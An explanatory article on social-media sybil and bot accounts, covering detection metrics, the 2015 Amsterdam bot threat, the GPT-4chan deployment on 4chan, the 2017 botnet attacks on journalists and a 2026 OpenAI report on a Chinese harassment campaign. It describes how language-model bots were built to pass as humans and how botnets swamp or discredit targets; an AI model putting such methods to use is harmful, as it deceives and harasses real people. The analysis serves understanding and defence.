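# Chatbot accounts that pass as people on social networks: harassment and detection

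## What a chatbot sybil is and how one operates

A chatbot sybil is a social media account run by a program that posts and replies under an invented identity, as though it were a person. A chatbot is any program that writes messages and answers people in ordinary language. A sybil is a false identity, usually one of many under a single operator. Operators use many of these accounts to sell things, spread links or make a political cause look popular, and some of the accounts insult or threaten people. Researchers have studied them mostly on Twitter, now X, where for years outside programs could read and post with few obstacles.

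### Where the word comes from

The term "Sybil" entered computing through research on peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work without a central server. A user of such a network might keep copies of a file on several remote machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. In 2002, John Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* that this protection fails if the several machines are really one machine under several names. He called forging many identities a Sybil attack. Brian Zill suggested the name, which comes from the title of Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

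Douceur's main result also applies to social networks. If no trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, a system can only set tests, such as a puzzle that uses computing time, and accept whoever passes. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If the system tests identities one after another instead of all at once, the attacker can pass as any number, because the same resources are free again for the next test. Social networks test new users one after another when they sign up. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues reported in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010) that Twitter asked a new user only to read a CAPTCHA, an image of distorted characters, and anyone who could pass that test once could pass it again a minute later.

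Researchers first studied social networks as a defence against sybils. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) reasoned that an attacker can invent any number of identities but cannot so easily get real people to trust them, so the fakes should form a cluster with few links to everyone else. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) looked for such clusters on Renren, then the largest social network in China, and mostly did not find them. Of some 660,000 sybil accounts that Renren had banned, more than 70 per cent had no link to any other sybil and had befriended ordinary users instead. These accounts were still sybils in Douceur's sense, many identities serving one person, and it mattered little whether they were run by hand or by a program.

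In research on Twitter, the emphasis of the term "sybil" moved from the fake identity to the program running the account. Alsaleh, Alarifi and colleagues (2014), in *TSD*, used "Sybils" for fake identities and user accounts. Two years later, the same research group used it for "machine-controlled Twitter accounts" in *Twitter turing test* (Alarifi, Alsaleh and Al-Salman, 2016). Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and found that 18 per cent used "sybil", often interchangeably with "bot". A later review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), combines the two ideas, defining sybil bots as automated accounts with forged identities.

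This loose use of the term causes confusion. Fifty false accounts that one person runs by hand are sybils in Douceur's sense, while a program with a single account is a sybil only in the later Twitter sense. The two can look alike to their targets, and people often blame bots for what a few humans with many accounts have done.

### The parts of an account

Researchers more often call an account run by software a "social bot". Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, define one as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. Researchers haven't settled how much automation an account needs to qualify. *Exploring social bots* (2024) found no agreed definition and settled for an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others. A social bot has much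 the same parts under any of these definitions.

Other users see a profile with a name, a photograph and a few lines of biography. The Renren sybils mostly had complete profiles with believable backgrounds and pictures of attractive young people. Yang and colleagues found that 77 per cent of a sample of 1,000 presented themselves as women, compared with 47 per cent of Renren's users overall. Recipients accepted 26 per cent of the sybils' friend requests and 79 per cent of those from normal users. Other operators impersonate a real person, copying their pictures and choosing a username that differs from theirs by a character or so.

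A program controls the profile through the platform's API, an interface that lets outside software read and post. Chu and colleagues observed that a program with an account's login details could use Twitter's API to do most of what a human user does. The program also controls when the account posts. Early bots could be recognized by how much they posted, but Ferrara and colleagues describe later ones that post on a human schedule, with a daily rhythm and occasional bursts.

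Either a schedule or an event triggers each post or reply. *BotVerse* (2026), a research simulation of social media with language-model agents as its users, provides for both. The crudest event-driven programs watch for posts that contain any word on a list and answer each with a stock reply, so the person who receives it may never have addressed the account or even heard of it. A hostile reply of this kind doesn't require anyone to have read the post or taken offence at it.

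The text may come from a template, a fixed sentence perhaps with a gap for a name. Templates are grammatical and easy to produce, but they repeat and don't fit any conversation well. When Chu and colleagues sorted accounts by hand, they counted specific answers as a sign of a person. Asked about the iPad, a person might praise the large touch screen, whereas "I like it" could be said of anything.

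A program can also recombine existing text, for instance by cutting up someone's old posts and joining pieces that plausibly follow one another. The resulting sentences are new, and some are nonsense. They may be posted without anyone reading them first, and they can be harmful even if the original text wasn't.

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write fluently on request, gets round most of these weaknesses. The controlling program passes it a description of the character to play along with the post to be answered, and the reply takes up what the other person wrote. Memory makes the character steadier. In *BotVerse* each agent scores the posts it has stored as

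S = α × recency + β × importance,

where recency falls off exponentially as a post ages, importance comes from the likes and reposts it received, and α and β set the weight of each. The score decides which memories go into the model's instructions, so an old exchange that drew a large audience can resurface while yesterday's small talk drops out. Language-model botnets have also turned up outside the laboratory, among them one on Twitter that researchers named fox8.

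"Botnet" here means a group of automated accounts under common control. (In computer security it more often means a set of hijacked computers, which is how Yu and colleagues use it.) A program that can run one account can run more largely by repeating the same steps, and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) describes hundreds or even thousands acting in unison. Yang and colleagues found tools for managing Renren sybils sold openly, one for $37. The accounts do not have to be busy. Chu and colleagues were surprised to find that bots had posted fewer tweets over their lifetimes than humans had. Twitter had suspended some of the bots, and others lay dormant until an operator activated them together. The main sign of common control is that accounts do the same thing at the same time, and several detection systems look for this.

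### Automation and abuse

Whether an account is automated and whether it is abusive are separate questions, and the answer to one settles nothing about the other.

| | Not abusive | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **A program posts** | A weather bot with forecasts for one city | A bot that sends insults to strangers |
| **A person posts** | An ordinary user | A troll, who posts to provoke or hurt |

Automation and abuse also call for different evidence. Posting forecasts every ten minutes, day and night, is evidence of a program, while a death threat is evidence of abuse whether a person or a program sent it. Stieglitz and colleagues classified only bots, by intent and by how closely they imitate a human, which adds a distinction that the table leaves out. An abusive chatbot sybil must both abuse people and imitate a human. A spam bot that posts the same line hundreds of times may be malicious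 without fooling anyone, and a customer-service chatbot may converse rather well and harm nobody.

Some accounts fit more than one row because both a person and a program post on them. These are called hybrids, or cyborgs. Chu and colleagues give the example of someone who sets a widget to post news headlines while away and logs in now and then to chat with friends. Many of the hybrids they examined belonged to companies, which combined an automatic feed with employees who answered customers. Hybrids posted more than either humans or bots. Researchers disagree on how to classify hybrids. Chu and colleagues put them in their own class, as Alarifi and colleagues later did. Oentaryo, Murdopo and colleagues (2016), in *On Profiling Bots in Social Media*, classified each one by whichever pattern dominated its posts. The same account could therefore count as human in one collection and as hybrid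 in another, so two detectors' results may not be directly comparable.

Harmless bots matter to anyone worried about harassment because there are so many of them. Oentaryo and colleagues collected Twitter accounts linked to Singapore in early 2014 and had volunteers check the active ones by hand. They found 589 bots, of which 105 were spam bots, 171 broadcast things like news or job openings, and 313 gathered material such as horoscopes and weather updates for their owners' own use. About 82 per cent of the bots were therefore harmless. A detector trained on such a collection learns mainly what harmless automation looks like, so when it flags an account, it has found a program but not necessarily an abuser. A detector trained only on spam bots, as in much of the earlier work, may instead learn the habits of spammers and miss other programs.

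Many harmless bots also declare themselves. As of May 2026, X's developer rules require automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator in the profile and link to a human-managed account. The rules forbid these accounts to impersonate humans, let them reply only to users who have engaged with them first, and require X's prior approval for AI-generated replies. They expressly allow weather accounts for particular cities. A covert bot that insults strangers breaks several of these rules regardless of what the insults say.

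The label depends on the operator, though. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the person managing the account switches it on. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, the owner ticks a box, which Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* calls a matter of politeness. The label also doesn't imply approval or blame. When Twitter tested labels in 2021 with ten developers who ran 532 bots in total, an employee explained in Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* that the label only signals automation. Declared bots are convenient for researchers because they are known to be automated. But they are also the bots least like hidden ones, so recognising them is a fairly easy test for a detector.

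### What counts as harassment

Harassment here means severe or persistent harmful behaviour online that targets a particular person or group. The definition follows PEN America's *Defining Online Harassment*, a glossary for writers and journalists. One death threat is severe enough to count as harassment. A steady run or coordinated burst of insults also counts, but a single insult usually doesn't.

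In *SoK*, a survey of more than 150 research papers and news stories, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues (2021) sort attacks by what the attacker needs, which helps show where automation would be useful. Insults and threats need only a channel to the target, so one account is enough. A pile-on needs a large group attacking one target together, and an operator with a botnet can simulate one. In impersonation, a hoax account, often with the target's own name or photograph, posts offensive things to discredit the target or draw further abuse. In false reporting, the target may see no message at all. Attackers coordinate complaints to a platform that the target has broken its rules, hoping moderators will suspend the target's account.

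Thomas and colleagues define harassment partly by the attacker's intent to cause emotional harm. This is hard to apply to bots, because a program has no intent, and if it recombines old phrases, its operator may never have meant the threat it produces. PEN America defines harassment by the behaviour and its severity, so its definition covers such a case. Both definitions require a specific target, which excludes most of what the bot literature calls malicious. Stieglitz and colleagues list spam, data theft, misinformation, the infiltration of companies and malware among the ill intents in the papers they reviewed, but not threats against individuals.

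### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new accounts. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots and 900 belong to people, and flags 120 as bots. If 80 of those are bots and 40 belong to people, the 40 are false positives.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots: 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of bots that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

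F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and that is the reason for using it. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 accounts would have perfect recall and 10 per cent precision. An ordinary average would give it 0.55, but its F1 is 0.18.

The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the classifier gets wrong, as in *SybilShield* (2013), another network-based defence. Here it is 40 out of 900, or 4.4 per cent. Precision also depends on how common bots are. Among 1,000 accounts with only 10 bots, the same classifier would catch 8 bots and wrongly flag about 44 people, so precision would drop to 15 per cent. Test collections often hold equal numbers of bots and humans, which makes precision look higher than it would be where bots are rarer.

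Precision also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. If 12 of the 120 flagged accounts are abusive bots, the classifier is right two times in three about automation but only one time in ten about abusive bots. Flagging the weather bot is correct when the target is automation and an error when the target is abusive bots.

Many classifiers, including Botometer, score how bot-like an account looks, and someone must then choose a cut-off. A higher cut-off generally means that the classifier wrongly flags fewer people but misses more bots. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst error, on the grounds that a platform would rather miss a bot than wrongly suspend a real user. A platform that follows this reasoning sets a high cut-off and accepts that some bots will stay up.

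## Programs that posted threats and abuse: the Amsterdam bot of 2015 and GPT-4chan in 2022

In February 2015, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a software developer in Amsterdam, about a death threat on Twitter. A program had written the threat, and neither van der Goot nor the program's maker had known that it would. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had a language model post on the forum 4chan, knowing that it would write abusive posts.

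### The Amsterdam bot

The account belonged to van der Goot, but a technology student known as Wxcafe had built the program behind it. Van der Goot told the press that the program cut random chunks from all their old tweets and tried to join them into new sentences, according to Tech Monitor. One result read "I seriously want to kill people" and referred to an upcoming event in Amsterdam, which Slate (2015) described as a fashion event.

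The bot posted the tweet during an exchange with another bot. Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* suggested that it might be the first robot-on-robot threat to involve the police. But according to van der Goot, the tweet was responding to the other bot's mention of the event and didn't threaten the other account.

An "internet detective" came across the tweet during other work, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Bot 'Issues' Death Threat, Police Investigate*. Nobody had complained about it. Van der Goot had to explain to the police what a Twitter bot was. Van der Goot deleted the bot, as the police wanted, and said they couldn't really blame the officers for taking the tweet seriously. Van der Goot also called the interview terrifying, Motherboard reported. The news reports mention no charge.

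Nearly all of this comes from van der Goot alone, who did not publicly identify the bot. Splinter acknowledged that the story might be a hoax. The technical part is easy to believe, though, because programs that recombine text produce sentences like this without human help.

### How two harmless sentences make a threat

The usual technique for such bots is a Markov chain, and van der Goot's description fits one. In its simplest form, the program chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. It first goes through the old text and counts which words follow which. The probability that word *b* comes after word *a* is then

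P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a appears),

where the end of a sentence counts as a word too. Suppose the archive holds just two sentences, "I want to meet people at the show" and "Hippos continue to kill people". The program has a choice at only three points:

| Current word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | "I" 1/2, "Hippos" 1/2 |
| "to" | "meet" 1/2, "kill" 1/2 |
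| "people" | "at" 1/2, (end of sentence) 1/2 |
| any other word | the one word that followed it, with probability 1 |

To write "I want to kill people at the show", the program must start with "I", go from "to" to "kill", and continue after "people" instead of stopping. The probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The program can write eight sentences, all equally likely, and two of them are the originals. Some of the others are silly, such as "Hippos continue to meet people at the show", but two are threats: "I want to kill people at the show" and "I want to kill people". So a quarter of what the program writes is threatening, although the archive contains no threats. This happens because, when the program chooses the word after "to", it no longer has any record of whether the sentence is about a person or a hippo.

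Bot makers can have the program choose each word based on the previous two instead of just one. In this tiny archive that would remove the problem, because the two sentences have no pair of words in common and the program could only repeat them. But in an archive of several thousand tweets, a pair like "want to" occurs often with different continuations, so the accidental joins come back. They also read more smoothly, which makes a bad one easier to mistake for something a person wrote.

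Such accidents can happen even if a bot rarely generates threatening sentences. If one sentence in 10,000 reads as a threat, a bot that posts one sentence an hour will post a threatening one about every fourteen months.

Van der Goot thought a list of forbidden words would be useless in practice, but Darius Kazemi, a prolific maker of bots, told Motherboard that all of his used one to screen out hate speech. A list suits slurs, which have few innocent uses. Threats are harder to block because people make them out of ordinary words. Blocking "kill" would have stopped the Amsterdam tweet, but it would also have stopped any remark about killing time, and "I want to hurt people" would still have gone through.

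### GPT-4chan

Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, started from GPT-J, a large language model that anyone could download. He fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a published collection of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, whose anonymous users often post racist, antisemitic and misogynist material. The collection held about 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, in 3.3 million threads according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

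The Next Web reported that Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could reply to other people's posts as a regular would. A Markov chain that uses only the previous one or two words can't do this. Kilcher said the model even wrote coherently about events that happened long after its training data ended.

Kilcher began with a single bot, which posted under the flag of the Seychelles. After a day he added nine more. Over the next 24 hours the bots left about 15,000 posts, roughly one every six seconds and more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. He turned the first bot off after 48 hours, by which time many users had decided that it was a bot. After some adjustments he ran the bots for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in some 7,000 threads.

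The Seychelles account gave itself away mostly through its behaviour. It posted all over the board at a rate that puzzled people, and some users suspected undercover government officials before they suspected a program. It also posted many replies with no text. Real users of /pol/ do this too, but they normally attach a picture, which the bot couldn't do.

Kilcher said that most users never noticed the other nine bots, and Fortune (2022) reported that the posts fooled many readers into thinking a human wrote them. No one surveyed the users, so this is weak evidence about how convincing the prose was. /pol/ was also an easy place to pass as human. As Annette Vee points out in *Automated Trolling* (2022), its users are all anonymous and constantly suspect one another of being federal agents, so a strange post doesn't stand out much.

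### The dispute over the experiment

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project and put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face restricted access and then removed it, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022). By then others had posted copies elsewhere.

Critics objected to both the posting and the release of the model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, said that no research ethics board would have approved the posting. The bots had put 30,000 discriminatory comments in front of people who hadn't consented, many of them underage and some of them members of the groups under attack. Kilcher called it a prank. He said that people expected bots and very bad language on /pol/, and that its users had suffered nothing worse than wondering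 about the person from the Seychelles. He repeatedly asked for one concrete instance of harm.

Another critic, Jonathan Mannhart, replied that a polluter could just as well ask to see the one case of lung cancer their smoke had caused. His point, that harm can occur without an identifiable victim, seems right. But the harm may still have been small, because the board already received around 150,000 posts a day, many of them hateful. Kurenkov, also a critic, thought the project harmful and unethical only "to some extent".

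Kilcher argued that releasing the model changed little because he had withheld the code that did the posting, most websites require a login that would defeat his method, and existing models could produce the same abuse. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a model already tuned for hate speech saves an abuser work, even if the abuser still has to write the posting program. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted it was significant.

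Kilcher also argued that the model had research value, because it scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Vee accepts this as a legitimate contribution, since it suggests that the test is a poor one. Kurenkov was less impressed, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could gain points by becoming more random. I think the critics have the stronger argument here, because neither interpretation of the score made a public download necessary. Kilcher had offered the logs of the bots' conversations to researchers who contacted him, and he could have shared the model in the same way.

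On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang said that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but that none applied to this deployment. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising the project, and Kilcher condemned the messages. This is the clearest harassment of a named individual in the affair, and nothing suggests that the bots were involved.

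### Who answers for the words

Van der Goot and Wxcafe wanted amusing near-sense, and their bot produced a threat by accident. Kilcher deliberately built a program that posted in the style of /pol/, although he didn't choose the individual posts. Much of a Markov bot's output is garbled, which helps people recognise it if they read the whole account, but not if they see only a single tweet that happens to make sense. GPT-4chan was more fluent and could write thousands of replies that fit the threads they appeared in.

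Detectives looked into the Amsterdam bot's single tweet, while the response to GPT-4chan's 30,000 posts was an open letter. This was probably because of the content of the posts. Police need to check a statement about killing people at a particular event, whoever wrote it, whereas abuse of whole groups was nothing new on /pol/.

According to van der Goot, the police held them responsible because the account was in their name and the words were theirs. The second reason is poor, because someone who tweeted "kill" and "people" in separate jokes hasn't written the sentence that a program makes from them. The first is better, if it means that van der Goot controlled the account and could switch it off. Naked Security's *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response* reported that van der Goot accepted having started the bot, but said it made no sense to treat its random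 output as a threat of their own.

More people contributed to GPT-4chan. Vee suggests that several parties might share responsibility, including the anonymous posters, the researchers who collected their posts, Hugging Face, and OpenAI, which helped develop powerful language models. Most of them had no say in what happened on /pol/ in 2022. Kilcher alone connected the model to the board. But if someone else downloads the model and uses it on another site, that person controls it there.

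### Whether a threat needs someone who means it

A Dutch case from before the Amsterdam incident shows what a criminal court may require the person behind a threat to have had in mind. In June 2012 the Middelburg District Court convicted a man who had tweeted that he would buy an AK-47 and open fire in a market square, with a hashtag recalling a mass shooting in Alphen aan den Rijn a few months earlier. He said he had been joking, but the court found nothing in the tweets to show it. *Threats via Twitter* (2013) reports that it was enough that he had knowingly accepted a significant chance of causing considerable fear. His sentence included 60 hours of community service and a suspended two-month prison term.

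Van der Goot would probably have passed this test. They admitted that a random generator could produce something bad, but knowing this is different from accepting a significant chance of it. The argument would have been harder to make if they had kept the bot running after the police visit. The penalty at stake was modest in any case. A guideline from the Dutch public prosecution service, in effect from that March, sets a fine of €400 for a first written threat and mentions Twitter (Openbaar Ministerie, 2015).

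In American law, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect "true threats". Slate's commentator thought that the Amsterdam tweet probably wasn't one, since a true threat required intent and the bot generated its text at random. The commentator also warned that laws against threats and harassment apply only to people, so a stalker might escape punishment by building a program to harass someone. That worry seems overstated, because a stalker who builds a program to frighten someone intends the fear just as much as one who types the messages. The gap in the law concerns operators who never meant any harm.

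In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take the words as threatening violence, as the Free Speech Center summarises the ruling. If a program posted the threat, prosecutors would naturally look for that awareness in its operator. Van der Goot had little reason to expect his bot to make a threat. Kilcher's position would have been weaker if one of his bots had threatened somebody, because the documentation he published with the model warned that it was very likely to produce offensive output. But that warning listed hate speech and toxicity, not threats, so a prosecutor would still have to show that he was aware of the risk of threats.

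The Court chose this rule to keep people from censoring themselves for fear of prosecution. Helen Norton, who served on Colorado's legal team in the case, argues in *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) that the Court considered the fear felt by speakers but not by their targets. Counterman had sent hundreds of messages to C.W., a musician he had never met, who stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Before the ruling, most lower courts had asked whether a reasonable person in the target's position would have feared for their safety. Norton prefers that test because the harm to the target does not depend on the speaker's state of mind.

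Calo (2015), in *For Whom the Bell Trolls*, had already made this point about the Amsterdam bot, arguing that a death threat is frightening even without a human source. This is plausible as long as the target doesn't know where the words came from. Someone who learns that a random generator wrote them has less to fear, although they may well wonder about whoever runs it. The Amsterdam case is also an awkward example, since the only reader known to have taken the tweet seriously was a detective. Norton cites three reasons for punishing threats from an earlier Supreme Court decision: the fear, the disruption that fear causes, and the chance that the violence will happen. A threat that nobody means can still cause fear and disruption.

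A recklessness standard can also favour operators who never read their program's output, because it is harder to prove that they were aware of the risk. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer, told Motherboard that a court might ask whether a bot's maker had been "willfully blind" to the consequences. That test would cover some of these cases, but not simple carelessness.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would drop the mental-state test for AI programs. They argue that the *Counterman* rule exists to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, train, host and use the program. For GPT-4chan, that duty would apply to Kilcher and perhaps Hugging Face, and no one would have to prove what the model "meant". Gervais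 and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat a system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a set of factors, without treating the system as a legal person.

The weak point in Ayres and Balkin's argument is that the people who make bots can be frightened into silence. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, contend that the First Amendment covers what a bot posts even when its maker couldn't have predicted it. They describe bots as a new tool that helps artists and researchers reach more people than they easily could by hand. A hobbyist who risked prosecution for every unlucky sentence a bot produced might stop making bots. True threats would remain unprotected either way. Much therefore depends on how much care counts as reasonable. For a bot like van der Goot's, a word filter and an occasional look at the output might be enough.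 Kilcher advised in his documentation against using GPT-4chan in the real world without strict limits, but he had already run it on a public forum for days.

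## False accounts used to intimidate: the 2017 attacks on journalists and China's "cyber special operations"

Unlike van der Goot and Kilcher, who had no particular victim in mind, someone in August 2017 used tens of thousands of Twitter accounts to target a few named journalists and researchers who had written about bots and far-right websites. The accounts retweeted, liked and followed in such numbers that some of the targets took it as a threat, though hardly any of the accounts wrote insults of their own. In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described an operation against critics of the Chinese government in which hundreds of people ran the false accounts and used AI to help.

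### The attacks of August 2017

On 19 August 2017 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, published an article about technology companies whose services helped extremist websites make money. One of the reporters, Lauren Kirchner, had contacted about 70 such sites for comment. Threats and insults filled her voicemail and inbox, and she asked the security guards in her building to turn away anyone who came looking for her. Her co-author Julia Angwin described what followed in ProPublica's *Cheap Tricks*.

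Three days after publication, a program began entering the reporters' email addresses into sign-up forms across the web. Angwin received 360 confirmation emails in an hour. None was hostile, but together they clogged the whole newsroom's email. ProPublica had to shut down the reporters' accounts, and the reporters lost a week of messages.

The next day, the Twitter accounts retweeted both Kirchner's notice that her email was down and a colleague's picture of his overflowing inbox. Angwin couldn't see why an enemy would make the reporters look more popular than they were. Then an account with 74 followers called ProPublica a hate group and a fake-news site, and within hours the tweet had been retweeted more than 23,000 times.

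ProPublica asked for help from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. ProPublica had used the lab's research that month in another article, about pro-Russian bots. DFRLab's *From Russia With #HateGroup?* (2017) traced the retweets to a network of false accounts. Overnight on 28 August, someone targeted the lab too, reviving two dormant accounts and giving them photos of its staff. One mocked Ben Nimmo, who had led the analysis, as "Veniamin Nimovitch" of the Kremlin. The other copied the profile of the lab's director and posted, "Our beloved friend and colleague Ben Nimmo passed away this morning", according to The Daily Beast's *The Day an Army of Bots Turned on Bot Researchers*. The New York Times' *He Combs the Web for Russian Bots. That Makes Him a Target* (2020) recounts that friends and colleagues who believed the post wrote in alarm.

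People who wrote about the attacks became targets too. After Joseph Cox reported on them for The Daily Beast, bots promptly retweeted and followed him, according to Sophos News. The security journalist Brian Krebs woke on 30 August to nearly 12,000 new followers and wrote about it that day (Krebs, 2017). *#BotSpot* (Nimmo, 2017) lists the earlier incidents, starting with one in July against Julia Davis, an analyst who writes about Russia.

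| Target | What the accounts did | Count | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Davis | Retweeted her post on Russian shelling of Ukraine | about 7,000 | Nimmo |
| Two ProPublica reporters | Retweeted one tweet by each | 1,200 each | ProPublica |
| ProPublica | Retweeted the "hate group" insult | over 23,000 | ProPublica |
| ProPublica | Retweeted a second insult | over 20,000 | ProPublica |
| Ben Nimmo | Retweeted the false death notice | over 21,000 | Nimmo |
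| Atlantic Council | Retweeted its praise of the lab's research | over 108,000 | Nimmo |
| Joseph Cox | Retweeted his story; followed him | 1,300; 300 | Sophos News |
| Brian Krebs | Retweeted and liked a tweet; followed him | over 12,000; almost 12,000 | Krebs |

These are counts of retweets and followers, and one account can appear in several rows. Some counts also changed during the counting. DFRLab first gave 12,000 for the second insult, and The New York Times later put the number of bots behind the death notice at 13,000.

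### How approval can be used as a threat

Almost nobody saw the bots' retweets except the people being retweeted. Nimmo told The Daily Beast that the bots were "standing in an empty room, shouting really, really, loudly". More than half of the accounts that followed Krebs had fewer than five followers, and over 2,700 had none.

The attacks reached their targets through Twitter's notifications, which tell users when someone retweets, likes or follows them. In an interview for Hromadske's *Expert Explains*, Nimmo described getting an update every minute that another two hundred accounts had retweeted one of his posts. This startled him at first and made his notifications useless for work. *#BotSpot* compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers use many computers to send a website more requests than it can handle. The email bombing of ProPublica worked the same way. Each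 message was harmless, so a filter for abusive words would have let them all through.

The numbers were also a message, according to the lab's director, who took the episode as a way of saying "we're here, we're watching you". This is an interpretation, since no operator ever explained the attack, but it fits the order of events. The bots went after ProPublica, then the researchers who analysed that attack, and then the journalists who reported on the researchers. The death notice was more clearly intimidation. It named its target, it frightened people who knew him, and a reader could take it as a hint about what might happen to him.

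Twitter restricted Cox's account soon after the bots followed him, with a notice about "unusual activity". Sophos News (2017) reported that Twitter lifted the restriction after a few hours, and presumed that Twitter had detected the suspicious retweets and wrongly connected Cox with them. Krebs thought the attack on his own account had probably also been meant to get it restricted.

Cox was a false positive, and his case is unusual because an outsider seems to have caused the error on purpose, or could do so next time. Twitter had good reason to be suspicious of accounts that suddenly gained many fake followers, because people buy followers to look popular. But users can't choose who follows them, so a detector that counts bot followers against an account lets anyone with a botnet bring other people's accounts under suspicion. Donara Barojan, another member of the lab, gained more than 1,000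 followers in the attack, most of them apparently automated. The Daily Beast suggested that one purpose might have been to discredit researchers who study fake accounts by giving them many fake followers.

### Programs, people and customers

Angwin wasn't sure whether the accounts were fully automated or belonged to people following instructions. The evidence suggests that programs ran most of them. One account connected with the first insult posted 1,610 tweets in about four hours, nearly seven a minute. The accounts behind the second insult liked and retweeted it in almost exactly the same order.

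Some of the bots were retweeting posts that exposed them, which no sensible operator would want. Nimmo guessed that they were reacting to the words "bot attack" together with the lab's username. To test this, the lab posted a tweet containing both, which got more than 500 retweets in nine minutes. A crude event-driven program like this also explains why bots swarmed a tweet about the affair by NATO's spokeswoman. The trigger didn't always work, so the rule was probably more complex than Nimmo had found.

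He then posted the same words and tagged Twitter's support team, so that every bot that retweeted them would report itself. The retweets reached about 86,000 and then fell to 35,000 overnight. Nimmo told Hromadske that Twitter had taken down more than 50,000 bots. That may be right, but the falling count doesn't prove it. Krebs's new followers also vanished within about a day, but most of the accounts he sampled were still active and had simply unfollowed him. But Angwin reported two months later that Twitter had deleted most of the accounts that had bothered ProPublica.

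People probably wrote the hostile posts. Hromadske describes the account that announced Nimmo's death as clearly not automated, and the second insult to ProPublica came from an account that posted obscene, nonsensical Russian. DFRLab found that Google Translate produced exactly the same nonsense from an English phrase. So it seems that a person, likely an English speaker, composed the abuse, and programs supplied the large number of accounts. One exception may be the two tweets that Angwin was still getting every morning two months later, one a sexist insult and the other an obscenity addressed to four reporters by name. They came from a new account each day, which made them hard to block. A program could easily do this, though a patient person could too.

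Nobody has established who was behind the attacks. On 25 August DFRLab wrote that the botnets looked commercial and should not be attributed to any group without more evidence. The accounts retweeted posts about football, online games and powerlifting in half a dozen languages, as bots for hire would. Five days later Nimmo concluded that pro-Kremlin individuals had most likely controlled or hired one of the botnets. He had matched the accounts' profile pictures across five incidents, including the one against Davis. He reasoned that American far-right activists might want to punish ProPublica but had no reason to care about a post on Russian artillery.

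The matching pictures are good evidence of a single botnet but much weaker evidence of a single customer, because a botnet for hire can serve a Russian client in July and an American one in August. ProPublica's reporters set up two test accounts and bought them thousands of retweets for about $100 in all. Krebs noticed that some of the bots that had followed him were now retweeting ProPublica's test. Angwin took this as a sign that Krebs's attacker had used the same paid services. If so, the attacker could have acted without a government's help and spent very little money.

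### The reports that a Chinese official asked ChatGPT to edit

Nimmo later became the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers, among other cases, a ChatGPT account that the company linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad, which the reports called "cyber special operations". OpenAI read the reports and banned the account.

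In mid-October 2025 the user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Most of what the reports describe is harassment of Chinese dissidents. OpenAI searched public websites for traces of it, with mixed results.

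| Target | What the user claimed | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|---|
| A pro-Taiwan account on X | Over 50 false accounts posted hostile comments about it; operators sent the owner terrorist images by direct message and filed false reports | No match given |
| Jie Lijian, a dissident | Operators spread a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone | Similar posts, which Voice of America had reported in 2023, and an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee |
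| Hui Bo, a dissident | Abusive replies, thousands of reports against him, dozens of accounts that looked like his | A restriction on his X account and many imitations of it, but no way to confirm the reports |
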